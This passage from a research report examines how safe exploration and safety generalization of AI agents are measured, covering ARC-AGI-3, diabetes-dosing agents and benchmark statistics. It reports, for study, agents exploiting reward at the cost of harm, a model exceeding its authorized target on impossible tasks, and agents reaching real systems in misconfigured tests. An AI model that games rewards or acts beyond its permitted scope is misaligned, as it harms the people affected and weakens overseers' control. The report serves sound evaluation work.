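| Substitute | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Recall of the exact tasks, if nothing leaks | Training on many similar tasks |
| Newly invented environments | Recall of the rules as well as the layout | Resemblance to training data the designers don't know about |
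| Generated variants | Recall of one particular layout | Familiarity with the rules that all variants share |
| Material newer than the training data | Recall of that material | Knowledge of older, similar material |
| Further training on known tasks | Uncertainty about the last stage of training | Everything the model learned before |

Generated variants are useful because the evaluator knows how far they are from each other, even without knowing how far each one is from the training data. If a model's safety violations rise steadily as the hazards move outward, the model is sensitive to that change, whatever it trained on.

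Evaluators can also combine randomization with tasks released after a model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after its cutoff. This rules out recall of the challenge, but the game is a sequel, and the model may well have learned the rules of the original in training.

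Outsiders who don't know a model's original training data can train it further on tasks they choose, then test it on tasks they held out from that training. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Llama 3.2 model learned customer-management tasks by imitating either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The same happened with a simulated quadcopter. A language model that handles unfamiliar tasks well may therefore still handle them less safely than familiar ones.

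### Learning from reward in the prompt

An agent may learn nothing during a test even if the task is unfamiliar. Early evidence that general-purpose language models could explore by trial and error was weak. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button produced a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. The model had 100 presses to find the best button, and its prompt contained the results of all earlier presses.

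Across dozens of combinations of model, prompt and settings, only one explored well. It was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of the presses and average reward for each button. The typical failure was to settle on a worse button early and never return to the best one. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the test in 5 of 10 runs. In a longer test of 200 presses, about 1 run in 40 failed in this way with the summary and about 5 in 40 with the raw list of results. On a dark grid, the equivalent of the summary would be a finished map of known hazards, so the agent would not have to do all the learning itself.

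Measuring only reward would have hidden GPT-4's poor exploration. On a scale from 0 for always pressing a worse button to 1 for always pressing the best, GPT-4 with the plain prompt had a median score of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that explores reliably. In a short test, an agent that commits early and happens to be right can score higher than one that keeps trying other buttons.

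These models date from 2023, and later results are more favorable. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found that models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters could learn classification tasks from reward alone, but the learning was unstable and the models reasoned poorly about their errors. That weakness matters for safety because a cost signals that something went wrong.

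The strongest evidence comes from Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*. After each attempt, they added the model's answer and a numerical reward to the prompt, then asked it to try again. In one version, the instructions alternated between trying something different and improving on the best earlier answers. They tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The rewards came from the model's own estimates of whether 24 was still within reach. After 50 attempts, it had solved 90 percent of 100 problems, compared with 49 percent when its attempts were independent.

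Song and colleagues also checked that the model was using its record of earlier attempts and rewards. Performance dropped when they set all rewards to zero and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. To rule out recall, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers, all published after its training cutoff, from their titles alone. The reward was the overlap with the real abstract. The overlap reached 0.59 over 200 attempts with rewards, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. This measure doesn't penalize extra words, so anyone repeating the test should check whether the abstracts just got longer.

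The 90 percent figure is the share of problems solved in at least one of 50 attempts. That is a fair measure for puzzles, where wrong answers do no harm, but it would be a poor one for a safety test because it leaves out the failed attempts, where the harm occurs.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests adaptation in interactive environments. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and acts using a few keys or a pointer. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the agent could learn in earlier ones.

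The foundation set up its own studio to invent the games. The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognizable objects and similarities to existing video games. They also check new games for overlap with each other. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. To confirm that random play can't beat any level after the first, a program presses keys at random for a million steps. Ten people try each game, and the foundation considers it only if at least two of them finish every level.

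There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition. The hidden games are deliberately out-of-distribution and share few rules with the public ones. This protects against developers who train on the public games, but how much the hidden games differ from a company's full training data remains unknown. The hidden games are also harder, so a drop from public to hidden scores doesn't measure only poor generalization. Outside researchers usually can't measure this drop, because the foundation does not release the hidden games for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), for example, describes an agent tested only on the public games.

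The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent for the level. The foundation stops agents at five times the human count, so a completed level is worth at least about 4 percent. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels have more weight, and the total score is the average over all games.

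### One model, two scores

At release, the best model on the semi-private games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the program around a model that passes it observations, manages its record and carries out its actions. The same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own context management.

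| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. At maximum effort, this extra memory raised the score by 36 percentage points.

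OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and a condensed history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, a frame takes 4,096, so the record held about 42 frames. One level of a public game takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

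The gap suggests that these models learn from their record, because the same model does much better when more of the record survives. A low score therefore can't show that a model is unable to adapt, since the harness may have removed what the model needed. In-context adaptation depends on both the language model and its memory system, so claims about it should name both. Comparisons across harnesses are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 percent.

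Neither score separates what Astra learned during a game from what it already knew from training. An evaluator could test this by clearing the record before a late level. If the agent then needs many more actions, it had been relying on rules it learned in earlier levels. If the number barely changes, it may already have known such rules, or the level may be easy to work out from scratch. Editing the record is harder with the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning it preserves. These tests are also expensive, since the standard run at maximum effort cost about $26,000.

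### Fewer actions can mean more harm

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that taking fewer actions means less exposure to hazards. This is true if all actions are about equally risky, but a safe route is often longer than a dangerous one. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) uses two small grids from AI Safety Gridworlds, which show that taking fewer actions can mean either less exposure or more.

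In one grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal, and pushing it forward leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. Judging by the rewards, this route takes 5 steps and the safe detour takes 7. With a human baseline of 5, the ARC-AGI-3 formula would give the harmful agent 100 percent and the careful one 51 percent. In the other grid, the route that disables the agent's off switch takes 12 steps, and the route that leaves it alone takes 8. With a baseline of 8, the safe agent would score 100 percent and the unsafe one 44 percent. The formula measures efficiency, and the more efficient route is the safe one only in the second grid.

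Mistakes in ARC-AGI-3 also have minor consequences. Some games have an Undo action, so a player can reverse a bad move with one more action. At least one game gives the player three lives, and an evaluator could report lost lives separately as a simple measure of the harm caused by mistakes.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) subtracts from a language-model agent's reward each time it makes a query before committing to an answer. The agent learns to weigh the value of information against this penalty. But a harmless query and a destructive one could carry the same penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't test whether the agent explores safely.

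### Tests that record harm

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts two pioneering safety benchmarks for language-model agents in 2023 and describes a broad, fragmented field by early 2026. It also explains that agents need their own tests because a filter can block a harmful sentence but can't undo a file deletion or a completed payment.

Most of these benchmarks judge what an agent does in a single attempt. *AgentHazard* (2026) covers sequences of computer actions that each look acceptable but together cause harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks in which an agent starts with a computer in a harmful state and has to get it out. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies agents that may quit a risky task, using ToolEmu, a framework that scores safety and helpfulness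 separately.

No benchmark for language-model agents yet appears to combine hidden hazards, repeated attempts and an explicit budget, as Kwon and colleagues do for small trained networks. Gallego's experiment comes closest. A frozen language model plans a route, and after each attempt it is told which steps triggered a danger warning, but not why. There are three rounds of three attempts. After each round, the model rewrites a short list of rules for itself, and only this list carries over to the next round.

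By the last round, the median number of warnings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was zero in all five grids. It often wrote specific rules, for example that a certain cell was dangerous only when entered from the north. Five text scenarios, including a database migration, gave similar results.

Without warnings to learn from, the agent could become less safe with experience. In a boat race where the agent can collect reward by going the wrong way, Claude went the right way by default and triggered no warnings. When it rewrote its rules using only reward, it learned to exploit the reward, and the median number of warnings rose to 45 in the last round. An evaluator who measured only how well the agent adapted to reward would miss this harm.

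Gallego also added false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, safety performance fell by 15 percent on average and by 59 percent in the most sensitive grid. He did not test missed warnings, which are probably the more dangerous error.

The experiment is an incomplete test of safe exploration because its main results cover only the last round, which leaves out the harm agents did while learning, and because it sets no limit on that harm. The grids have also been public since 2017, so the models' training data may include descriptions of them. Generating variants in which a different cell is dangerous would make recalling those descriptions less useful.

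An agent's notes can make it less safe even when they contain nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents with fixed parameters collect notes from ordinary web tasks, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behavior rose from 37 to 51 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 22 percent. When they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38 and 17 percent, so the content of the notes caused the increase. The notes described how to complete tasks and gave few reasons to stop. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

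This study measures obedience to harmful requests, but its design can also be used to test for accidents during exploration. After an agent has gained experience on safe tasks, the evaluator can introduce a new hazard and compare the harm the agent does with the harm done by an agent with an empty record. If the experienced agent does more harm, its earlier success has made it less careful.

### Containing the test itself

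In 2026, agents under test reached real systems through misconfigured evaluations, so the test environment must keep agents away from real systems. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the ARC-AGI-3 competition does this by running agents in a sandbox without access to outside networks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses a second language model to simulate the result of each action, so the agent has no real tools or files to act on. This makes the test less realistic, because the second model may misjudge what the action would have done.

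Containment also lets an evaluator count each attempt to leave the permitted area as a violation, even if the barrier holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes such a test, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI reported these figures for its own models, and an outside evaluator would need tasks that OpenAI has not seen to confirm them.

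## What a good score says about safety in deployment

Suppose an agent stays within its budget on every test map. A warehouse operator would like to conclude that a robot trained in the same way will be safe in her building. That conclusion depends on at least five assumptions:

- The cost function captures the harm that matters.
- The building differs from the training tasks in roughly the way the test maps did.
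- The agent learns of each harm as soon as it happens.
- After a mistake, the robot can start again undamaged.
- The test included enough tasks to reveal rare failures.

The conclusion depends on all five assumptions. If they were independent and the operator were 90 percent sure of each, she would be only 59 percent sure that they all hold. Researchers have tested the assumption about unfamiliar conditions most directly, using simulated patients.

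### Safe for one patient, unsafe for the next

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low within hours, and too little leaves it too high. The right dose depends on traits that vary from person to person and that the agent can't observe, such as insulin sensitivity. Every five minutes, the agent receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time until the next meal. It then recommends a dose and an amount of carbohydrate. The simulator rejects some dangerous recommendations, such as insulin when the reading is below 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL).

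Kwon and colleagues used 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. For every combination of age group and diabetes type, they trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on one patient for 5 million steps, in episodes of one simulated day. They then tested the trained agents for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in the age group, with no further training. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

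The algorithms cover the main ways to enforce a cost limit during training. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO adjust a cost multiplier. CPO and FOCOPS search for the best policy update within the limit, and PCPO and CUP correct updates that exceed it. CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

The results use two clinical measures. *Time in range* is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *risk index* grows as glucose moves away from normal levels and reflects the greater danger of low glucose. The targets were a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5.

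| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
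| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none of these seven did on new patients. Their average time in range fell from 85.8 to 75.4 percent, so new patients spent about two and a half more hours per day outside the range. PCPO, the eighth algorithm, failed in training, so its results are not evidence about generalization.

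The training scores also poorly predicted which algorithm would be safest on new patients. FOCOPS had the second-lowest risk index on the training patients but the fifth-lowest on new ones, while CPO went from fourth-lowest to lowest. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the ranking on new patients is uncertain too.

The detailed results for each diabetes type are slightly better than the summary above, though the seven algorithms still miss both targets when averaged over the three types. In 5 of the 21 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, new patients met both targets on average. This happened with CPO, for example, for both types with a pump. In every diabetes type, all seven algorithms caused more low-glucose events than high-glucose events, which are less dangerous.

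Generalization was harder in this study than in the Safe ICRL benchmarks because each agent trained on only one patient and could not use a record of earlier days to adapt to a new patient. An in-context agent trained on hundreds of patients might do better, but it would have to learn a patient's insulin sensitivity partly from the effects of its own doses, some of which could be too high. The study also measured the gap in clinical outcomes, not in the cost that the algorithms limited in training. The results are therefore strong evidence that meeting a constraint in training doesn't guarantee safety for new patients, but they don't show how an in-context agent would perform.

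Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety by adding a shield that predicts a patient's glucose over the next two hours for several possible actions and makes the dangerous ones less likely. In type 2 patients with a pump, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points to 95.1 percent and PPO-Lag's by 14.2 points to 93.0 percent. But in type 2 patients without a pump, TRPO-Lag gained only 0.7 points and still missed both targets.

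The shield's predictor also adapts to each patient from recent readings without changing its parameters, much as an in-context agent would. This reduced its average prediction error by 1 to 10 percent compared with fixed weights for each diabetes type. The gain is modest, so most of the shield's benefit probably comes from predicting an action's consequences rather than from adapting to each patient.

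### From the simulator to physical robots

Moving an agent from a simulator to a physical robot changes many things at once, such as friction, sensor noise and motor delays. *SPiDR* (2025) presents a method for training a safe policy entirely in simulation and using it on a robot without further learning. On two physical platforms, the policies satisfied their constraints and did substantially better than the other methods tested, on both safety and performance. A policy can therefore stay safe after the transfer, but this depends on how developers train it.

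This result concerns a finished policy. It does not test an in-context agent, which also has to explore on the robot itself.

Researchers have achieved safe learning on physical systems in a more restricted form. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that start with a set of policies known to be safe and gradually expand it. These methods learned quickly and safely on real systems, but they work only for controllers with a few adjustable numbers, such as the simple feedback rules common in industrial machines. ActSafe extends the idea to large neural networks, including ones that act on camera images. It learns a model of how the system behaves, estimates the model's uncertainty, and explores only with policies that would be safe even under the worst plausible version of the model. The experiments used simulated benchmarks.

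As and colleagues prove that an idealized version of ActSafe stays safe throughout learning with high probability. The proof requires a known cost function, at least one safe policy at the start, dynamics and costs that change smoothly, and a model whose uncertainty estimates are reliable. These conditions exclude some simple tasks, such as one with a fixed cost that begins abruptly at a speed limit, because that cost does not change smoothly.

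As and colleagues suggest getting the safe starting policy from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. If it comes from a simulator, the guarantee on the real robot depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. A proof of safe exploration makes its assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to check them at the site.

### Harm that the cost signal misses or reports late

A benchmark's cost function defines what counts as harm. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) points out that benchmarks supply this function, while in practice writing it down is the hard part.

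A second shield in the diabetes study shows the danger of a cost function that covers only part of the harm. This shield used fixed rules, similar to the safety features of commercial insulin pumps, to block insulin or require food when glucose was low or falling. For PPO-Lag in type 1 patients, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 percent, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0 to 14.2 percent and the risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4. The shield would have scored as a clear success on a benchmark that counted only low glucose as harm.

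Haroon and Fleming tried to avoid the need for a complete cost function. Their method learns from recorded episodes and from judgments about which of two short clips is safer and whether an episode exceeded its budget. It uses 200 of the budget judgments to check a selection of safe-looking episodes, then trains an agent to imitate that selection. The procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes exceeded the budget. If the evidence is too weak, it does not issue a certificate.

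The resulting agents stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the procedure issued certificates on only four. Each certificate covers the training data, not the agent's later behavior. The benchmark's own cost function supplied the judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would make them. It does suggest that simple judgments could replace a detailed cost formula where people can recognize harm but can't easily define it.

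*Delayed harm* causes a different problem because it has to be traced to the right action. An insulin dose may look harmless for an hour and then combine with an earlier dose to push glucose too low. The diabetes simulator therefore calculates the reward by predicting the next two hours twice, once with the recommended action and once without it. This requires a model of digestion and insulin. There is no such calculation for a warehouse robot that weakens a shelf by bumping into it.

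On the dark grid, a designer could test for this by reporting each cost five steps late. By the time an agent learned of its first hazard, it would have taken five more steps. If those steps were all onto unknown squares and hazards were spread uniformly, it would have hit about 1.6 more hazards on average. Its figure for the remaining budget would be out of date throughout, and unless it had practiced with delays, it would probably attribute the cost to the wrong square.

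*Irreversible harm* undermines trial and error. The diabetes simulator ends an episode if glucose falls below 10 mg/dL, then restores the patient and lets the agent start again. A real patient at that level could die. The dark grid would have the same problem if hazards could destroy the robot. When hazards are spread uniformly, the average search there hits 12.5 of them. With a 2 percent chance of destruction per hit, about one robot in five would not survive the search, and learning in later episodes could not help those robots.

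### What zero failures can rule out

Even an agent with a perfect score may fail on some tasks that the test did not include. Suppose that it fails on a share $p$ of all tasks the generator can produce. The probability that $n$ independent test tasks reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

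The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 30 test layouts and no failures, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5$ percent. If a company installed such an agent in 1,000 buildings like those layouts, the test would not rule out failures in 95 of them.

The next table gives the limit for several test sizes, with examples of tests that had that many independent cases. The examples illustrate only test size, since several of the agents in them failed.

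| Independent tasks without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Robot platforms in *SPiDR* |
| 9 | 28% | New patients in one age group of the diabetes study |
| 30 | 9.5% | Layouts in the later test of PointGoal |
| 100 | 3.0% | Tasks per environment in the test of the shield for in-context agents |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

The tasks have to be independent, so 20 episodes on one layout count as one trial. The evaluator also has to define failure before the test. The definition could count a run as a failure if any episode goes over budget, because a limit on expected cost would permit rare disasters. If the test has one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by $n$.

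This calculation covers only tasks that the generator could have produced. If a share $u$ of real sites is unlike anything in the test, the agent may fail on all of them, and the overall failure rate could be as high as

$$u + (1-u)\,\frac{3}{n}.$$

Suppose 5 percent of buildings have features that the generator never produces, such as glass walls or ramps. After 30 test layouts without a failure, up to about 14 percent of all buildings could still cause one. After 3,000 the figure is 5.1 percent, and more layouts from the same generator can't bring it below 5. At that point, the evaluator learns more by adding new kinds of task than by adding layouts.

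### What benchmarks can establish

Evaluators need far less evidence to refute a claim of safety than to support one. If an agent fails on 10 percent of layouts, a test with 30 layouts has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one failure, which is enough to refute the claim that the agent always stays within budget.

A failure on a simple benchmark is especially informative. On the dark grid, the agent gets a correct cost signal after every step, a fresh start after every episode and a map that never changes. If it can't control its costs after training for exactly this situation, we have little reason to trust it where the cost signal is late or incomplete. Developers can also let the agent fail thousands of times on the benchmark without hurting anyone.

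Benchmarks also let researchers compare methods under equal conditions. Kwon and colleagues ran SCARED on the same five benchmarks as their shield for in-context agents, so they could measure what the shield added. Such comparisons still depend on comparable training data.

Testing agents at a range of budgets also exposes those that ignore their budget, as did the two parameter-updating agents that Moeini and colleagues tested. Safe AD's total return on the dark grid even tended to fall as its budget grew, although its return target changed at the same time.

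Haroon and Fleming found the same weakness in a constrained decision transformer on other tasks. On eight navigation tasks, the agent exceeded its budget at every cost target they tried, including targets as low as a fifth of the budget. Lowering the target did not make the agent safe, but training it on the certified selection of episodes did. In this case, the benchmark revealed a fault and helped confirm a repair.

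### Toy tasks, a published shift and labeled hazards

Critics can object that the tasks are too small. A grid with 81 squares and 25 hazards has no people, moving vehicles or shelves that can fall. An agent may handle it by remembering a few dozen squares, which would not help in a warehouse with thousands of objects. Small tasks do let designers calculate the best possible result, run many controls and find out why an agent failed, none of which is easy in a realistic simulator. These advantages support using the benchmarks for research and for finding faults, but not treating success on them as evidence of safety in a warehouse.

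The objection about tuning is more serious, because tuning can make even the benchmark score misleading. Moeini and colleagues published the rule that moves goals and hazards toward the edge. A developer who knows it can train an agent to walk outward and search along the edge, where most test goals lie. The agent's score would rise without any improvement in its ability to adapt, and it might do worse in a building where the goal is close to the start. Developers who try ten designs and keep the one with the best test score will also gradually fit their agent to the test, even if they don't intend to.

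In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues tested how the shield copes when patients ignore some recommendations. They tried four penalty strengths for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest time in range. A clinic would have to choose the strength in advance, so its results would probably be somewhat worse. Even with the best of the four strengths, CRPO's time in range with the shield fell from 86.2 percent when patients followed every recommendation to 76.5 percent when they followed half. Kwon and colleagues also list overfitting to the simulator's measures as a risk of their benchmark.

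Evaluators can reduce this problem by withholding tasks. Haroon and Fleming developed their method on 15 tasks, then froze all its settings before testing it on five tasks from a different benchmark suite. A benchmark organizer could also keep the type of shift secret, as well as the individual maps. Secret tests lose some of their value when developers learn their scores, so organizers need a supply of new ones.

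The hardest objection to answer is that every hazard comes with a cost signal. Suppose 5 of the 25 hazards on the dark grid do real damage but produce no cost, and the goal is in a corner. Once the agent has found the other 20, it can plan a route of eight moves that avoids them. If the hazards are spread uniformly, 59 squares other than the start and the goal still appear safe, and 5 of them are not. The chance that the seven squares on the way to the goal include at least one silent hazard is

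$$1 - \frac{54}{59}\times\frac{53}{58}\times\cdots\times\frac{48}{53} \approx 0.48.$$

On about half of these maps, the agent would do damage every time it walked its "safe" route. If it repeated the route for 40 episodes, it would do damage at least 40 times, but its recorded cost would stay at zero.

Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that this risk remains and say their framework "should be complemented by human oversight and additional safety mechanisms." Evaluators could measure part of the risk by including silent hazards in the test and counting the damage separately from the agent's own costs. But they can include only hazards they have thought of, so some of this risk will remain until people observe the agent in real use.

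### Evidence to require before real use

Whoever decides whether to use an agent should therefore ask for more than one score, because each kind of evidence in the table tests something the others can't.

| Evidence | What it tests | A result that should delay use |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds and degrees of shift | Whether safety depends on one familiar kind of change | Costs exceed the budget while the agent still appears useful |
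| Tasks and shifts withheld from the developer | Whether tuning inflated the score | The agent does clearly worse on withheld tasks of similar difficulty |
| Silent hazards and delayed costs | Whether the agent depends on a perfect cost signal | It keeps repeating harm that it can't detect |
| A simulator built for the intended use | Whether the agent copes with realistic dynamics | One group of patients or sites has many more violations than the rest |
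| A monitored trial | Whether harm occurs that no simulator included | An independent observer finds harm missing from the agent's record |

The shifts in a benchmark should reflect the intended use. A warehouse robot needs tests with new layouts, slippery floors, moving obstacles and worn motors. An insulin controller needs tests with different patients, missed meals, exercise and faulty readings. The diabetes study covers much of the physical variation but mostly assumes that patients follow every accepted recommendation. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the shield's predictions wrong.

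A domain simulator also needs validation against real data. The virtual patients in the diabetes study come from a simulator lineage that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts, which is stronger evidence of realism than most benchmarks have. But the virtual patients with type 2 diabetes are based on a hybrid of several models, and all results come from simulation. Kwon and colleagues therefore call for tests with real or partly real clinical data, followed by clinical trials planned in advance.

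A monitored trial can begin with the agent making recommendations and a person making the decisions. This reveals many bad decisions before they cause harm, but it can't fully test exploration, because the agent doesn't observe the results of actions the person rejects. In the next stage, the agent can act at a few sites with a small budget, a person who can stop it, and physical limits on the damage it can do. Someone should measure harm independently of the cost signal, for instance by inspecting shelves or taking separate blood samples. Before the trial begins, the operator should also set the level of harm that will end it.

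The zero-failure bound applies to these trials too. After ten sites without a failure, the failure rate among similar sites could still be as high as 26 percent, and it takes 59 failure-free sites to bring that limit below 5 percent. An operator can therefore justify expanding from ten sites to a few dozen under supervision, but not removing the supervision.
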